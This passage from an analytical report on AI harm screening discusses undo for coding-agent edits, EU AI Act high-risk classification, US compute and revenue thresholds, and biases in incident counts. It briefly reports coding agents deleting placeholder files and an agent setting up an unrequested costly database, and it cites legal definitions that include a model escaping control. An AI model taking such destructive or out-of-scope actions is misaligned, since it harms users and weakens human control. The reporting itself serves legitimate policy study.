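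Undo is most useful for actions that auto mode doesn't screen. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 dangerous actions go to the classifier and the other 300 are edits inside the project, which don't. The classifier stops 83% of the 700, so 119 get through along with all 300 edits, for a total of 419 harms. If programmers can undo nine-tenths of the harmful edits by restoring earlier versions of the files, the total falls to 149. A classifier that missed nothing would only reduce it to 300.

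The agent's own training also affects every action. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten incidents in which agents had destroyed something, and tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on them with approval requests turned off. In nine incidents, neither agent did any harm in 27 sessions. In the tenth, which involved placeholder files, both deleted files every time. With only three sessions per incident, the nine good results can't rule out occasional failures. The tenth suggests that relying on training alone is risky, because a weakness shared by two agents exposes every user of either one.

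Nobody can take back a sent email or a leaked password, and files are recoverable only if someone saved an earlier version. Someone also has to notice the damage in time to undo it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a programmer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an expensive database and duplicated services that already existed. He could have deleted them the same day, but he found out six months later, when he got a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30.

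## Classing AI systems and uses as high-risk

Legislators screen whole AI systems much as developers screen conversations and actions. They choose a feature they associate with danger, such as a system's purpose or the computing power used to train it, and impose extra duties on companies whose systems have it.

### The European list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product that an outside body must check before sale, such as certain medical devices, or a part that keeps such a product safe. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the list's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

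The risk feature for the listed uses is a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines this as the purpose specified by the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, while a general chatbot that gives a tenant bad legal advice normally isn't.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the lowest level, minimal risk, as a residual category for every system that fits no other level. A system belongs there because it lacks the listed features, whether or not anyone has measured its risk.

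A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing for an assessment. A system that converts CVs to a standard format would probably qualify for this exemption. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, and this probably includes those that rank job applicants.

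This exemption works like a second test on flagged cases, so it can release systems but never add any. The provider runs the test itself and has an obvious interest in the result, though it has to document its reasoning and register the system. Suppose 20 of 100 listed systems are dangerous. If providers correctly release 40 harmless systems and wrongly release two dangerous ones, the PPV rises from 20% to 31%. If they release 70 harmless systems and ten dangerous ones, it rises to 50%. A regulator who looked only at the remaining systems would prefer the second result, even though providers had released half of the dangerous systems.

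The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only if they fall within its eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended law. Adding a harmful use outside those areas would require new legislation.

Companies don't yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the requirements for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in July,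 open for comment until the 23rd.

### Thresholds for computing power and revenue

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose to put on a list, so the European Commission's *Article 51* uses the amount of computation in training instead. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations), the Act presumes that the model has the capabilities that put it in the class with "systemic risk". The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class if it is as capable as those models or has as much impact.

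American states have set the threshold ten times higher and added a second criterion, the developer's revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds as earlier laws in California and New York.

| Law | Feature | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, listed uses | Intended purpose | Risk management, testing, records | December 2027 |
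| EU, regulated products | Product needs an outside safety check | Much the same | August 2028 |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Notify the Commission, keep the model safe and secure | August 2025 |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as New York | Same, plus yearly outside audits | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |

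The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every developer of a model above the compute threshold to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Revenue indicates who can afford these duties better than it indicates whose model is dangerous. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as a larger rival's without having to publish a plan.

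These laws also limit which harms count. In New York's law and the Senate's version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The attack in Tumbler Ridge, which killed or injured 35 people, would not have qualified even if a chatbot had contributed to it, because it had too few victims and did not involve a model in any of these ways.

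An incident with fewer victims can still be critical, for example if the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. But ten ordinary cases of misuse that each injure 40 people would not be critical, even though they injure 400 people in total.

### How a compute threshold ages

As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

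Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a smaller model can then do what only a huge one could do before. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes C operations to train, the threshold is T, and better methods divide the computation needed by g every year. Developers can produce the ability without passing the threshold after

years = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

If C is 2 × 10^26 and g is 3, that takes about eight months for the American threshold and 2.7 years for the European one. If g is 2, it takes one year and 4.3 years. (These values are invented, and progress may be faster for some abilities than for others.)

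Nearly every model above the threshold might still have the ability, so the PPV would look excellent. But the capture rate would fall, because more and more of the models with the ability would be below the threshold.

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission should raise the threshold over time if it aims to flag only the most advanced models, but lower it if it aims to flag every model above a fixed level of danger, even if that means flagging hundreds of developers.

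The European Commission leans towards the first aim in its published answers on general-purpose models. It says the threshold should capture the most advanced models, and that the models in the class may change as society adapts to more powerful AI. That is reasonable if defences improve as quickly as dangerous abilities spread. Otherwise, a model that leaves the class is as dangerous as before, and more people can make one like it.

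The Commission can add individual models, which helps to cover those below the threshold. New York and Illinois define a frontier model by its computation alone, although officials can recommend changes to the law in yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029. Both definitions include the computation used for later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. If a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, neither definition expressly counts the large model's computation.

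### How many systems are high-risk

The best available estimates of the share of AI systems that are high-risk under European law come from Germany. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) examined more than 100 AI systems used in companies and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%. The study used drafts of the law, and according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the data don't account for the exemption for listed systems and come mainly from industry.

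A later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German AI startups. Researchers combined legal expertise with classification by a language model and checked the results by hand. They couldn't classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25%) were high-risk, 147 (26%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48%) were low-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 is between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the unclassified startups are high-risk.

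However, the researchers classified each startup by its riskiest use of AI. If every startup had four uses and only the riskiest could be high-risk, about 6% of uses would be high-risk. German startups may also differ from the companies that supply most of the AI people use.

By the share formula, if 25% of AI systems are high-risk, those systems cause most of the harm when they are on average more than three times as harmful as the others. If only 6% are high-risk, they must be more than 15 times as harmful.

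Counting systems is questionable because a chatbot with 100 million users and a program used by one school would each count once. If high-risk systems accounted for 1% of all uses of AI, those uses would have to be, on average, more than 99 times as harmful as ordinary ones to cause most of the harm. None of the German figures measures the share of uses that are high-risk.

### What incident reports can show

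Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of AI harms by legal class, or even sorted recorded incidents by whether these laws would have covered the AI systems involved. Lambros and Wilson sorted thousands of incident reports, but by type of security flaw.

Sorting the existing reports by legal class would probably not settle the question either. An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and reports it. The odds that a recorded harm comes from a high-risk system are

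odds in the database = true odds × (reporting rate for high-risk systems / reporting rate for ordinary systems)

Suppose high-risk systems cause 345 of 1,000 harms, as in the running example. If people report 20% of those harms and 2% of the others, the database will contain about 69 harms from high-risk systems and 13 from ordinary ones, so the high-risk class will seem to cause 84% of the harm. If the reporting rates are reversed, it will seem to cause 5%.

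Public reports of AI harms could over-represent either high-risk uses or ordinary ones. Journalists may take more interest in a wrongful arrest than in thousands of slightly bad answers about tax. But a chatbot user can save an alarming conversation and share it, while someone who is refused a loan may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Reports also rarely contain enough detail for a legal classification, which depends on the purpose the provider specified and sometimes on how much a person relied on the output. appliedAI studied systems rather than news stories about them, and still couldn't classify 40% of them as high-risk or not.

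A better count would start from harms that people record whether or not they suspect AI. Researchers could draw random samples of consumer complaints, medical errors and refused benefit claims, investigate whether an AI system contributed to each, and have two lawyers independently decide whether that system is high-risk. With 400 AI-related harms, they could estimate the share involving high-risk systems to within about five percentage points. If AI contributed to one in 200 of the recorded harms, they would need to investigate about 80,000 records to find 400.

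To find the relative risk, the researchers would also need a survey of how much people use each class of system. If s is the high-risk share of harms and h is the high-risk share of uses, then

relative risk = [s / (1 − s)] / [h / (1 − h)]

They would also need to record how severe each harm was, and they should start before December 2027. Once the high-risk duties apply, a low count of harms in that class could mean either that the systems were never very dangerous or that the duties worked.

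### Harm that the classes miss

The main argument against relying on lists and thresholds is that ordinary uses may together cause a lot of harm. Suppose ordinary AI systems cost 100 million people an average of €5 a year through bad advice and small mistakes, while high-risk systems wrongly deny 10,000 people something worth €10,000. The first group loses €500 million and the second €100 million, yet the strictest duties would apply only to the systems that harmed the second group.

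One reply is that oversight is expensive, so regulators should use it where each check prevents the most harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) call the scope of the high-risk class "limited and proportionate". Suppose an audit costs €50,000 and prevents half of a system's harm. If a high-risk system causes €200,000 of harm a year and an ordinary one €20,000, auditing the high-risk system produces a net gain of €50,000, while auditing the ordinary one produces a net loss of €40,000. This is a good argument against auditing every system but a weaker one against cheap duties, because a measure that costs €1,000 and prevents a tenth of the harm would still produce a net gain of €1,000 for each ordinary system.

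Another reply is that a rare catastrophe can outweigh a huge number of small harms. One incident at the states' threshold of $1 billion equals 200 million losses of $5. This is the strongest case for screening models by capability, since the class can matter even if it accounts for few incidents. But the argument is hard to check against experience. After ten years without a catastrophe, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, assuming it had stayed constant. Legislators therefore have to rely on tests of what models can do and on judgements about who might misuse them.

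Defenders of narrow classes can also point out that other laws still apply to ordinary systems. The AI Act leaves EU consumer protection and product safety law in place, and the New York and Illinois laws add to existing duties. A person harmed by a chatbot may therefore have a legal claim even if no AI law classes the chatbot as risky.

General liability works best for large, obvious harms. Hardly anyone will sue over €5, and many people won't know that AI caused their loss. If only 1% of victims recover their losses, the company pays for 1% of the harm and has little reason to prevent the rest. A consumer agency or a group lawsuit can combine many small claims, but someone first has to notice the pattern. Liability also works poorly for catastrophes, because the damage may exceed what the company can pay.

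None of these replies shows that ordinary uses cause little harm, but together they make a reasonable case for keeping the most expensive duties narrow.

### Duties that apply to every system

Very little of the AI Act applies to all AI systems. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on high-risk systems, one on systems subject to transparency duties and four that apply to every system. The number of articles is a crude measure, since one short article can affect far more people than 30 long ones.

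The transparency duties depend on what a system does, not on whether it is high-risk. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that a computer can recognise it as artificial. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and will apply to older ones from 2 December. The Omnibus did not postpone other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

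These duties are close to a population strategy, but their broad coverage helps only if they lower the risk. A label might make a fake video less convincing, but telling someone that a chatbot is a machine doesn't improve its medical advice. If high-risk systems cause 34.5% of all harm and the duties for that class prevent a fifth of that harm, a universal measure has to reduce total harm by about 7% to prevent as much.

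Incident reporting may be a better candidate for a universal duty, because most of the cost comes only when something goes wrong. A company with a harmless spelling checker would rarely have anything to report. Small companies would still need to know what counts as an incident, and a broad definition could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The AI Act already has a narrow definition, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights law.

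That definition covers any AI system, but the duty to report falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk. The Illinois Senate's bill encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models.

Limiting reports to the flagged class creates the same verification bias as checking only flagged patients. One of the Commission's criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list is how much harm authorities have heard about, and they will hear most about uses already on the list.
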